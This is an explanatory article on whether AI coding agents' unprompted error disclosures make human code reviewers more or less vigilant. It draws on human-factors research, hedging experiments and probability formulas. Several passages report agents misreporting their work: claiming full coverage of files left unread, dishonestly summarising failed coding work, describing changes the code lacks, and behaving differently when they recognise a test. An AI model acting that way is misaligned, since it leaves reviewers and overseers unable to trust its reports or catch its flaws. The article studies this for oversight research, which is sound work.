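# Does AI self-disclosure of errors change how vigilantly humans review its code?

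## Code review, AI error reports and what vigilance means

Code review means reading a proposed change to a program to find faults and decide whether to accept it. Reviewers used to read code written by colleagues, but much of what they read now comes from coding agents, AI systems that plan, write, run and edit code over many steps and then report what they did. These reports increasingly include problems with the work, such as a test that still fails, a case the code does not handle, or a guess about what the user wanted. How these disclosures affect reviewers is an open question. They might prompt a closer look at the whole change, or they might lead reviewers to assume that anything the agent did not mention is fine.

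The question gained a concrete occasion in May 2026, when Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4.8. In the announcement Anthropic wrote that the model was around four times less likely than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, "to allow flaws in code it has written to pass unremarked". Early testers, by the company's account, also found it readier to flag uncertainty about its work. (Opus 4.8 is no longer the newest of its line: Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its successor, Opus 5, dates from July.)

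The announcement gives no base rate for "four times less likely", so the share of flaws left unmentioned could have fallen from 40% to 10% or from 8% to 2%. Anthropic measured what the model wrote, as it did in a related test of work summaries in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8. Neither test measured what readers then did with the code.

The same announcement introduced a feature that lets the model run hundreds of subagents in parallel and carry out migrations across hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Hardly anyone will read a change of that size line by line. Reviewers depend more on the agent's account of a change as the change gets larger, and it matters more how they treat the parts that the account leaves out.

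### What the reviewer receives

Agents commonly deliver their work as a pull request, a proposed change submitted for review with a written description. On GitHub, a widely used code-hosting site, reviewers see the diff, which GitHub's *Reviewing your proposed changes* describes as showing everything the change adds or modifies, usually alongside test results and the agent's description. Reviewers can also open the session logs, which GitHub's *Using the Copilot coding agent logs* recommends for understanding how its Copilot agent approached the task.

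These materials deserve different levels of trust. The diff is the change itself. Test results come from running the code, but the agent may have written the tests too, and passing tests cover only what somebody thought to test. The description is the agent's own account of its work, and admissions of error normally appear there.

In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) call the description the primary channel between agent and reviewer, and they measure how well it matches the code. Across 23,247 pull requests from five agents, their automatic score flagged 406 descriptions (1.7%) as badly mismatched with the code change. This figure is rough, because on 600 pull requests that two of the authors labelled by hand, the score caught only about 55% of the misaligned descriptions, and about a quarter of those it flagged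 were false positives. Among 432 partly or wholly misaligned descriptions that the team sorted by type, 45.4% listed changes that the code did not contain and 22.0% left out significant changes. Omitting a change is different from omitting a flaw, but a reviewer who relies mainly on the description will miss either one.

Finding faults is only one purpose of code review. GitHub's tutorial mentions catching bugs, spotting missing error handling and improving readability. The repository studies gathered in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) show that reviewers of agents' code also raise documentation, style, testing and security. Here, vigilance means only the search for faults. Some projects require a second person to take part in that search. Under the rules in GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a repository requires approvals, the approval of the person who assigned Copilot the task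 does not count, so another reviewer must approve the work. That reviewer may know little about the task beyond what is in the description.

### What counts as an error disclosure

An error disclosure is an AI's unprompted statement that its own work has a particular flaw, gap or uncertainty. Admitting a bug when the user asks about bugs doesn't count, because that user was already suspicious. The statement must also identify where the problem lies, such as in a function, a kind of input or an assumption.

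An AI's report of its own errors is easy to confuse with other signals that invite caution. A label saying that an AI wrote the code applies to the whole change, so it may make a reviewer warier in general but doesn't indicate which lines to check first. The notice that AI can make mistakes appears beside good and bad work alike, so it doesn't help reviewers tell them apart. GitHub's standing advice to check Copilot's pull requests thoroughly has the same limitation.

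A confidence score is more similar to error disclosure. It is a number, say 0.9, that expresses how likely an output is to be correct, and it varies with the work. But a score normally comes with every output, so a high score gives the reader an explicit assurance, right or wrong. With error disclosure, the reader can only infer that code is sound from the lack of a reported flaw. Once an agent has shown that it mentions flaws, code about which it mentions none begins to look clean. The agent may have checked that code and found nothing, never checked it, or noticed a problem and left it out, and its description would read the same in each case.

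### Compliance and reliance on silence

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, studied this problem long ago with alarms. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), Joachim Meyer raised the possibility that trust in a warning system has two dimensions, compliance and reliance. He analyzed the distinction more fully in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Compliance means acting on a warning, and reliance means not taking precautions as long as no warning comes. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, describe a compliant operator as one who quickly switches attention to the alarm and responds, and a reliant operator as one who gives time to other tasks and counts on the system to raise the alarm if something goes wrong. Because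 "reliance" in everyday English covers almost any use of a machine, "reliance on silence" is a safer term for checking less because no warning came.

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to let customers download their old invoices. The agent writes the code and correctly notes in its description that dates follow London time, so an order placed late in the evening in New York will carry the next day's date. The agent does not mention that the code also fetches invoices by number without checking that they belong to the customer who is asking. Anyone who changes the number in the web address can read a stranger's invoice.

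The reviewer sees the note about dates, opens the relevant function, confirms the fault, asks for a fix, checks the fix and approves the change. The reviewer has complied with the warning faultlessly, but never opened the file that fetches invoices, because the agent had reported no problem there and its reports seemed to cover the weak parts of its work. That file is missing a permission check, so a much worse flaw goes live. A colleague who dismissed the date problem as trivial but read every line anyway would have had a good chance of catching it. A person can have the habit of acting on warnings without the habit of checking code that has none, or the reverse, so a single rating of "trust in the agent" will not reveal which habit a person has.

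The comparison with alarms is imperfect in one respect. In the simple warning systems that Douer and Meyer model, each item gets either an alarm or an all-clear. An agent's description can contain a warning about one function and nothing about the next forty, so the reviewer has to comply with the warning and rely on the absence of others within the same limited review time.

Relying on a system's silence can be reasonable. In the theory that Douer and Meyer use, a fault is most likely after an alarm from a dependable system and least likely when the system is quiet, with the ordinary rate in between. A sensible operator should therefore want more evidence before declaring a fault when no alarm has sounded. How much less a reviewer can reasonably check depends on how many real flaws the system misses. A reviewer who cuts back further is relying on the system too much, while one who ignores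 the silence of a very dependable system is wasting effort.

### Complacency and bias

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less because one expects it to work. Parasuraman and Manzey's review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), finds that complacency occurs under multiple-task load, when manual work competes with the automated task for the operator's attention. A programmer with six pull requests to review and their own code to finish is plausibly in that position. Complacency can occur without a warning system. Someone who has accepted thirty good changes from an agent may skim the thirty-first even if the agent has never disclosed an error.

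An upgraded model may write better code and also admit more of its flaws, which gives reviewers two separate reasons to relax. If they then check the code less, the drop alone does not show which reason caused it.

Automation bias is the tendency to let a system's output replace one's own search and judgement. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the system did not point to it, as with the invoice permissions. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice from the system despite having better evidence available. An example would be a reviewer "repairing" a correct date function without checking it because the agent had reported a fault there. Excessive compliance tends to produce errors of commission, and excessive reliance on silence tends to produce errors of omission. Omissions are probably the bigger worry for error disclosure, because a false report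 of a flaw mostly just wastes someone's time on a check, while an omission leaves a fault in the program with nobody looking for it.

### How researchers measure vigilance

Nobody can observe thoroughness directly, so studies count something that ought to go with it.

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | Plant known flaws in a change and count those the reviewer reports | Mixes skill with effort; credits the reviewer with flaws that the agent had already disclosed |
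| Time spent | Log the time from opening the change to the decision | A slow review may reflect confusion or a phone call; experts are quick |
| Lines read | Track eye movements or scrolling | Eyes can pass over a line that the reader has not understood |
| Tests run | Record the commands the reviewer executes | Rerunning the agent's tests repeats the agent's blind spots; some people find faults by reading |

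The number of flaws found comes closest to measuring what matters, provided the researcher counts disclosed and undisclosed flaws separately. The first invoice reviewer caught one of two flaws but missed the only undisclosed one, the permission fault. This does not prove that the agent's note did harm, since the same person might have missed that fault without the note. Testing whether it did requires a comparison with people who review the same change without any report.

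Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, whose experiment found the two responses separate but not fully independent, wrote that comparison into their definitions. They start from a threshold, c, which expresses how much evidence a person wants before declaring a fault:

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

H is the share of faulty items that the person marks as faulty, F is the share of sound items that the person wrongly marks as faulty, and z converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve. A higher c means a person who is slower to suspect. Then:

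compliance = c without any aid − c after a warning

reliance = c after no warning − c without any aid

A hypothetical reviewer with no report from the agent marks 80% of faulty functions and 20% of sound ones as faulty, which gives a threshold of 0. When the agent provides a report, the same reviewer marks 50% of the faulty functions and 5% of the sound ones among those the report doesn't mention. The threshold rises to about 0.82, so reliance on silence is 0.82. The reviewer has become less ready to suspect a fault, but the ability to tell good code from bad, z(H) − z(F), has hardly changed, from 1.68 to 1.64.

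The formula suits tasks in which people look at every item, such as the briefly flashed images in that experiment. But a code reviewer can skip a file. A reviewer who does so marks no real errors and no false ones in it, so H and F are both zero and the formula yields no usable number. Studies of code review therefore also need to record how long reviewers spend or what they read.

Outside the laboratory, researchers mostly study code review through the traces it leaves on GitHub, and it is hard to tell from these whether a human reviewed a change at all. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 84.0% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests had either no recorded review or reviews only by other agents, while 15.9% had a visible human reviewer. Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, used a set of the same size from the same database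 and found feedback on 7,408 pull requests, or 22%, after removing comments from bot accounts. The figures presumably differ because the studies used different rules for what counts as a trace. Both may also understate human checking, because a maintainer can read a change closely and accept it without writing anything.

When people do leave comments, how much they comment is an ambiguous sign of vigilance. An analysis of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, found that humans reviewing AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than when reviewing human-written code. The extra rounds could reflect more careful reviewing or code that needed more repairs.

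Review speed and acceptance rates are also hard to interpret. Watanabe and colleagues report that maintainers merged 82.6% of pull requests from OpenAI's Codex and 43.0% of those from GitHub Copilot. The median Codex request was resolved in 0.02 hours, a little over a minute, and the median Copilot request in 13 hours. A minute is too short for a serious review, but the Codex user may have read the code before opening the pull request, and the Copilot request may have spent some of its 13 hours in a queue. They also found that pull requests got faster responses when their descriptions had more headings and lists. This structure may help people understand a change sooner, or it may lead them to read less of the code. Watanabe and colleagues add that these requests may have contained simpler changes or better code.

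In Gong and colleagues' data, two of these proxies point in opposite directions. Maintainers accepted only 28.3% of pull requests whose descriptions badly mismatched the code, against 80.0% of the rest, which looks like vigilance. Yet the mismatched requests received fewer recorded reviews on average (0.42 against 0.74) and fewer comments (0.37 against 0.64). A likely reason is that many of them were unfinished. The team advises reviewers to look out for empty diffs and leftover "work in progress" markers, and a maintainer can close such a request in seconds without searching the code.

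## Three views of what disclosure does to reviewers

GitHub records cannot settle whether error disclosures make reviewers more or less careful, so people who take a position argue from their own work with coding agents, experiments on other tasks and older research on warning systems. Some expect disclosure to improve review because it directs reviewers' limited attention to the code that most needs it. Others expect reviewers to assume that whatever an agent doesn't mention is fine, and to do so more readily as its reports improve. A third group would give an agent's account of its own work little weight in either direction and judge a change by tests, its risk and evidence from outside the agent.

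### Disclosure sends attention to weak spots

AI developers present flagging as a service to the user. Anthropic described Opus 4.8 as a better collaborator partly because it points out flaws more readily, and contrasted it with models that confidently claim progress on thin evidence. The company did not claim that this makes users check the code more thoroughly. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that claim. Based on a survey of 239 practitioners about AI-authored pull requests, it recommends that review tools show unresolved uncertainty to help reviewers decide when code is trustworthy enough to merge. It draws on human-AI interaction research, which holds that people need to see a system's limits before they can sensibly accept, question or override its output.

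The case for disclosure starts from reviewers' limited attention. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes someone who goes from producing 200 lines of code a day to 2,000. Nobody can read ten times as much code with the same care, so it helps to know where to begin. If the agent in the invoice example had written that it never checked who owns an invoice, the reviewer would have opened the right file first.

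Disclosure may also stop reviewers from assuming that the code is finished. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis (2026) argues that language models write code that looks plausible even when it is wrong, so reviewers trust it more than they should. Programmers who write a change by hand have to understand the surrounding code for it to work, but reviewers can approve a change they only think they understand, and once the automated tests pass, nothing in the process exposes the mistake. Spinellis does not propose disclosure as a remedy, but a note that a function mishandles some input would at least make the reviewer pause.

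A reviewer might also learn from repeated disclosures what an agent tends to get wrong. Someone who has seen it disclose three time-zone bugs will probably check dates more carefully in the next change, whether or not the agent mentions them.

Experiments on wording give this view some support. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% with "I would answer it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". People are therefore likely to go along with most of what a model writes if it never expresses doubt. UC Irvine (2025) likewise publicised a study by its researchers as showing that uncertainty phrasing can help users gauge accuracy.

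### The main experiment on hedged answers

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment that supporters of disclosure can most easily cite. The researchers recruited 404 people online and asked each of them eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw an answer to each question from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had adapted these answers from real ones by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four of the eight were wrong. Participants could click the links in an answer or search the web before deciding.

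One group saw the answers without hedges. For a second group, half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For a third group, half opened with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A fourth group answered without AI.

| Group | Gave the AI's answer | Answered correctly | Used own web search (self-reported) | Minutes per question |
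|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 19.1% | 2.13 |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 23.2% | 2.03 |
| AI, first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 27.0% | 2.10 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 92.9% | 1.57 |

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges moved both figures in the same direction, but not significantly, and the three AI groups did not differ reliably in searching or time spent. In an exploratory analysis, the gain in accuracy came from people accepting fewer wrong answers. When the AI was wrong, people who saw no hedges answered correctly only 33.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for people without AI. Overall, the first-person group did no better than people without AI.

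The comparison within the first-person group fits the argument about attention. Participants reported searching the web themselves for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. Across the two hedged groups, 13 people wrote that the system's uncertainty had prompted them to search.

But Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. Accuracy rose because participants had been trusting the system far too much, so any reason for doubt helped. If 95% of an agent's functions were sound, the same indiscriminate doubt would mostly lead reviewers to question good code. Each hedge also applied to a whole short answer, so the experiment could not show how flagging one function affects how carefully reviewers check the others.

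Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, reused many of Kim and colleagues' measures with 192 people and another eight medical questions, again with half of the AI's answers wrong. They showed uncertainty through scores or highlighting instead of hedges, for the whole answer, each reasoning step or each word. None of the displays improved accuracy, which was 65.7% without a display and between 61.7% and 64.8% with one. This result doesn't show whether "I'm not sure" would help again, but it counts against a general rule that people decide better when they can see a system's uncertainty. The team suspects that the model's scores were too confident to help much and that the questions were hard.

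The accuracy of warnings matters a lot in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026). In its puzzle task, a person describes a piece and an AI picks and places it. The 210 participants judged recorded moves, mostly without seeing the board. Given only the AI's ordinary messages, they accepted wrong moves about as often as right ones (78.3% and 79.0%). A precise description of the chosen piece cut acceptance of wrong moves to 57.1%. When the researchers then added hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones, acceptance of wrong moves fell to 36.4%, while participants still accepted 73.7% of right moves.

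The researchers used the answer key to place the hedges, so no real agent could place them that well. When the hedges instead followed the model's stated uncertainty, participants accepted 50.2% of wrong moves and only 60.1% of right ones. Disclosure can help a person find errors, but much of the benefit disappears when the model is poor at identifying its own errors.

Weak evidence from everyday conversations points in the same direction. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used an AI classifier to label users' replies in 489,283 chatbot exchanges. Uncertain wording from the chatbot tended to accompany both requests for support and outright disputes, with a slight tilt towards requests, including in technical help. This does not show that the hedge caused the checking, because a hard question may produce both a hedge and a suspicious user. The logs also don't capture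 checks that users made elsewhere without mentioning them.

### Silence becomes clearance

The opposing view is that disclosure makes reviewers less vigilant about flaws the agent doesn't report, even if they deal properly with every flaw it does. If the reports keep turning out to be correct, the reviewer concludes that the agent notices and reports its mistakes, so it would have mentioned any others. The reviewer then spends less time on code without a reported flaw, which is where all the undisclosed flaws are. A more reliable agent leaves fewer flaws undisclosed, but it also gives the reviewer more reason to stop looking for them.

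This argument comes from human-factors research, in particular Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance. It applies to any reviewer who relaxes more than the agent's record justifies, even one who isn't lazy.

Programmers who warn about complacency usually attribute it to a slightly different cause, agents that do good work. The software consultancy Thoughtworks observed in *Complacency with AI-generated code* (2024) that a few good experiences with an assistant tempt people to review its suggestions less vigilantly. In 2025 it added that agents make this worse by producing larger sets of changes. Spinellis warns of automation bias and gives a missing handler or test as an example of an error of omission.

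In October 2025, Willison (2025) suspected that working well with agents meant developing a sense of when close review was unnecessary, and called this "deeply uncomfortable". By May 2026 he no longer reviewed every line, even in production code. He compared the agent to another team in a large company, whose service he would use without reading its source until something broke. The comparison bothered him because an agent, unlike a team, has no professional reputation to lose. He also saw an element of what safety researchers call the normalization of deviance, because each time unreviewed code turns out fine, the risk grows that he will trust the agent at the wrong moment.

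These warnings could plausibly extend to disclosure. An agent that regularly admits its mistakes builds up something like the reputation that Willison found missing, and a reviewer could rely on that record as he relies on another team's. But neither Willison, Thoughtworks nor Spinellis makes this argument in these pieces.

The experiments give the argument mixed support. When Villavicencio and colleagues showed a score for each step of reasoning, the estimated share of questions on which people clicked a link fell from 55.7% to 31.8%, and the share on which they searched the web fell from 34.2% to 24.7%. Participants who saw scores were also less confident in their own answers than those who did not. The team suggests that they judged the answer's reliability from the display instead of going to outside sources. The system's report on itself therefore reduced checking, as the argument predicts,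 although accuracy did not measurably suffer. But the display scored every step, so participants never had to interpret the absence of a score.

A participant in Kim and colleagues' study came closer to describing clearance: "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time," but the group figures do not show it. If hedges on some answers had made the rest look safe, people who saw hedges should have done worse on unhedged wrong answers than people who never saw one. The group that never saw a hedge scored 33.0%, compared with 32.8% for the group shown impersonal hedges and 43.6% for the group shown first-person ones. These are exploratory estimates from separate statistical models, so small differences mean little, but neither hedged group's score suggests that unhedged answers became more persuasive.

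The puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues had mixed results. When hedges were placed using the answer key, acceptance of wrong moves without a hedge fell from 51% to 37%, as if doubt had spread to the neighbouring moves. When hedges were placed using the model's own uncertainty, acceptance of wrong moves without a hedge rose from 56% to 62%. This rise is consistent with the clearance argument but was not statistically significant.

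Neither study fairly tests the strongest form of the argument. Participants took part in one session of roughly 20 to 25 minutes, and the hedges in Kim and colleagues' study were random, so participants could learn nothing reliable from their absence. A programmer, however, may work with the same agent for months and find its disclosures correct nearly every time.

### Evidence should outrank self-description

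A reviewer can also choose to infer little from the agent's report. Rahman and colleagues want review tools to distinguish claims that an AI generated from evidence that a human has validated. They asked practitioners matching questions about pull requests by people and by AI, and 61.1% said they require more evidence for the AI's. For AI-authored work, 55.2% said that their own reasoning through the critical cases is what most often satisfies them that they have verified a change enough to approve it, compared with 28.5% for human work. These figures are self-reported, and reviewers may overstate their care. Rahman and colleagues also want uncertainty to be visible, so they would show reviewers the agent's doubts without counting its assurances as proof.

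Practitioners who hold this view do not necessarily want people to read more code. In a note on coding agents, Willison (2026) wrote that the key skill is to instruct them confidently and then verify the result, and that "eyeballing" every line was never the most effective way to verify it. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, whom Willison (2026) quoted in September, wants production code by Claude to meet a higher bar than human code. He listed the company's safeguards, including tests, automated code and security reviews, and fuzzers, which feed software unusual inputs until something breaks. Claude runs several of these safeguards itself, so they are not fully independent of the code's author, but a crash triggered by a fuzzer is real regardless of how the agent describes the code.

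The reason for discounting reassurance is that models are often wrong without any sign of doubt. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%. Those figures imply an overall error rate of about 44%, so an unhedged answer was only about four percentage points less likely to be wrong than the average answer. When a question left out something essential, the models stated an assumption or noted the gap in 27 of 471 attempted answers. The models were not asked to assess themselves, and an agent trained to report flaws in its code may do much better.

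An AI's description of its own work can also persuade people whether or not it is right. In *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the system provided sources. An agent's confident account of why its code works may have the same effect as an explanation, while a failing test is more like a source because the reviewer can check it.

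In a similar comparison from the puzzle study, Poelitz and colleagues let one group see the board, with the AI's ordinary messages and no hedges. That group accepted 30.1% of wrong moves, about as few as the group that got perfectly placed hedges on half of the mistakes, though it also accepted somewhat fewer right moves. Disclosure remains attractive for code because a software change is much harder to take in at a glance than a four-piece puzzle.

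Even on this view, disclosures are worth following up. If the agent notes that invoice dates follow London time, the reviewer knows where to look and what to look for, and can confirm it in a minute. But if the agent doesn't mention permissions, the reviewer has no claim to confirm. A consistent reviewer would therefore check every disclosed flaw, then decide how carefully to check the rest based on what could go wrong there. They would carefully read code that gives out customers' invoices, whatever the agent wrote. This keeps the reviewer from assuming code is sound because the agent reported no flaw in it, but it gives up most of the time that a trustworthy report might have saved.

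### The facts in dispute

Part of the disagreement comes from mixing two outcomes. A reviewer can become less vigilant while fewer flaws survive review, because the agent has pointed some of them out. Suppose a reviewer working without a report finds a share r of all flaws. The agent then discloses a share d, the reviewer confirms all of those, and finds a share u of the undisclosed ones. The total found is

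d + (1 − d)u

which is lower than r only if u falls below (r − d)/(1 − d). For a reviewer who finds half of all flaws alone and an agent that discloses 30%, the threshold is about 29%. The reviewer's search of the undisclosed flaws would have to become that poor before disclosure did net harm. If the agent disclosed 60%, no loss of vigilance could outweigh the gain. The sum counts every flaw equally, though, and one open door to strangers' invoices matters more than several wrong dates.

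The completeness of the reports determines d, and therefore how much a reviewer can reasonably relax. Insisting on independent evidence for every part of a change wastes effort if the agent discloses nearly all of the flaws in its code, but relaxing is dangerous if it discloses a quarter of them. The reports also have to be complete for serious flaws, since an agent could report many trivial ones and miss the few that matter.

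The clearance argument also depends on how reviewers interpret silence. It holds only if, as the agent's record improves, they increasingly assume that it checked the code it didn't mention and found it sound. The argument for disclosure depends on reviewers keeping some doubt about that code, or at least on the flags helping more than any loss of doubt hurts.

Flags might narrow the search even for a reviewer who infers nothing from the absence of a flag. Confirming and fixing the date bug takes time, and finding one fault can make the job feel done. Either a narrowed search or reliance on missing flags would explain why the reviewer of the invoice change never opened the file with the missing permission check. Reliance on missing flags should grow with experience of an agent, while a narrowed search could appear on the first change. The two also need different remedies, because a warning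 that the report is incomplete addresses a mistaken inference but doesn't give the reviewer more time.

Finally, the possible loss depends on how much checking reviewers do now, which sets r. Rahman and colleagues' respondents mostly say they are stricter with AI-written code, and reviewers who are that careful could lose a good deal of vigilance. Someone who has stopped reading routine changes, as Willison has, would miss most of the undisclosed flaws in them anyway, so even an incomplete report would probably help them.

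## How much an AI's silence says about its code

A change with no reported flaw may still contain one. The chance that it does depends on p, the chance that any given change has a flaw, and on s, the disclosure rate, which is the share of real flaws that the agent's reports mention (d in the sum above). For simplicity, suppose that each change has at most one flaw and that the agent never reports a flaw that isn't there.

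The agent then reports nothing in two situations. Either the change is sound, which has probability 1 − p, or it has a flaw that the report leaves out, which has probability p(1 − s). Together these come to 1 − ps, so

chance of a flaw given silence = p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

| Changes that have a flaw (p) | s = 0 | s = 0.3 | s = 0.6 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 7% | 4% | 1% |
| 30% | 30% | 23% | 15% | 4% |
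| 50% | 50% | 41% | 29% | 9% |

Silence multiplies the odds of a flaw by 1 − s, so the same increase in s reduces the chance of a flaw by a larger proportion when s is already high. When 30% of changes have a flaw, raising s from 0 to 0.3 lowers the chance of a flaw after silence by about a quarter, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 cuts that chance to less than a third of its previous value. Anthropic's "four times less likely" would correspond to the second increase if the share of unmentioned flaws had fallen from 40% to 10%.

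How often an agent makes mistakes matters as much as how readily it discloses them. A change with no reported mistake is about as safe from an agent that makes mistakes in 5% of its changes and discloses none as from one that makes mistakes in 30% and discloses nine-tenths of them.

A starting figure of 30% is realistic for demanding work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 consecutive requests drawn from the histories of 140 open-source projects, and checked every submission with tests the agents could not see. Depending on the model, 16% to 34% of submissions failed these tests. The agents were building on their own earlier code, including its mistakes, and requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from working code. An undisclosed flaw therefore raises p for whatever the agent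 builds on top of it.

The assumption that agents don't report imaginary flaws looks fairly safe. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compared the agents' final reports with session records. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The sample is small, but a few false reports would barely change the formula's result. With p = 0.30 and s = 0.6, if an agent wrongly flagged a tenth of its sound changes, the chance of a flaw after silence would rise only from 15% to 16%.

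Using a single value of s is a bigger simplification, because an agent may disclose some kinds of flaw much more reliably than others. Suppose 5% of an agent's changes lack a permission check and the agent mentions only a tenth of these. Silence then lowers the chance of a missing check from 5% to about 4.5%, even if the agent reliably reports failing tests and awkward dates.

### When disclosure does net harm

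The formula gives the risk that remains in a silent change. The earlier sum gave the point at which disclosure does net harm. Written as a loss set against a gain, and assuming that somebody fixes every disclosed flaw, the same condition also shows why it matters which flaws the agent discloses:

(1 − s) × (fall in catch rate on undisclosed flaws) > s × (share of disclosed flaws the reviewer would have missed)

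Suppose a piece of code has 100 flaws, and a reviewer working alone would catch 60% of them, whatever their kind. If an agent reports 30 of the flaws, the reviewer learns of 12 that they would have missed. The reviewer then misses more flaws overall only if the report leads them to miss more than 12 extra flaws among the other 70. For that to happen, their catch rate on those 70 would have to fall from 60% to below about 43%.

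A higher disclosure rate gives less protection than it seems to if the agent reports the flaws that are easy to find. Suppose the agent discloses 60 of 100 flaws, and without the report the reviewer would catch 90% of those 60 but only 30% of the other 40. Only six of the disclosed flaws are ones the reviewer would have missed. The reviewer would also have caught 12 of the undisclosed flaws. If the report makes the reviewer less vigilant and that number drops below six, a catch rate of 15%, more flaws get through than if the agent had disclosed nothing.

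This reviewer finds 66 of the 100 flaws without help. If the reviewer caught easy and hard flaws at the same rate, the same disclosure rate would lead to about 20 more flaws being caught, and the catch rate on undisclosed flaws would have to fall from 66% to 15% before disclosure did net harm. When the agent discloses the easy flaws, the catch rate on the rest only has to fall from 30% to 15%. The size of the actual drop is a question for experiments on silent warning systems.

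Weighting each flaw by the damage it would do accounts for severity, and s then becomes the share of the damage that the agent discloses. Suppose an agent reports 60% of its flaws, but these are mostly trivial and account for 20% of the possible damage, and a reviewer catches 60% of flaws, whatever their severity. The reviewer could stop searching and still break even on the number of flaws caught, but disclosure increases the damage missed if the catch rate on undisclosed flaws falls below 50%.

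The assumption that disclosed flaws get fixed is optimistic if the agent does the fixing. Cuadron and Gupta told agents that a submission had failed verification and allowed one round of repair. The agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their failures, or between a quarter and a half when the message named the failing test. The same problem applies to flaws that a reviewer finds unaided, however. If repairs fail equally often in both cases, the gain and the loss shrink by the same proportion and the threshold does not change.

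### Laboratory tests of honest reporting

Measuring s directly would require a full list of the flaws in an agent's code and a count of those the agent mentions in its reports. The available studies measure similar but importantly different things.

Anthropic's code-summary honesty test measures whether a model honestly summarises a prefilled transcript of failed coding work. The company selects transcripts likely to lead a model to gloss over the failure. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a guide to the system card for those two models, reports dishonest summary rates of 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6.

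That is a large improvement. The 4.6% is the rate of dishonest summaries in transcripts chosen for temptation, so the rate in ordinary work could well be lower. But the share of flaws that Fable 5 leaves out of its reports could be much higher, because these transcripts contain failures the model can see, and the test does not cover flaws it never noticed.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) cites figures from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, a later model. Anthropic checks a model's internal activity for signs that it is treating the situation as a test and letting this influence a real choice. It found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema complains, Anthropic gives little estimate of how much this changes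 the model's behaviour, so outsiders cannot adjust an honesty rate to account for it.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes OverclaimBench, which lets agents themselves create the gap between what they report and what they did. The researchers asked 12 agents to review sets of files in five scenarios, including a security audit of a billing service and a go/no-go check on a payments service. The files all fitted within what each model could process at once. Tool records showed which files an agent had read, and the test was lenient, since reading one distinctive line counted as reading the file. Another language model then compared each agent's report with that record.

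In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. It explicitly claimed full coverage in 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, did not mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in only 19.6%. The prompts had asked the agents to explain how they scoped the review, so these figures don't show how often agents would disclose a gap unprompted.

These counts make it possible to try out the formula. Here the "flaw" is an unread file, and the last column shows how often a report that admitted no gap nevertheless had one. (The calculation assumes that agents which read every file did not report a gap.)

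| Agent | Reviews with an unread file | Share of those that admitted it | Chance of an unread file when the report admitted none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 25% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 41% | 48% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 5% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 4% | 77% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 24% | 78% |
| All 12 agents | 68% | 20% | 63% |

Across all agents, the chance of an unread file was 68% overall and 63% when the agent admitted no gaps, a difference too small to be much use. Fable 5 and Grok-4.6 admitted their gaps about equally often, but Grok skipped files much more often, so its silence was much less reassuring. Opus 5 was the most candid of the 12 agents, but when it admitted no gaps, it was no less likely to have left a file unread than Fable 5, which read more.

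Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Agents that had read at least part of every file missed 32.4% of them, and agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2%. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed the most, 76.8%, but their users had a reason to look at the rest. About four-fifths of all the missed defects were in reviews whose reports gave no such reason.

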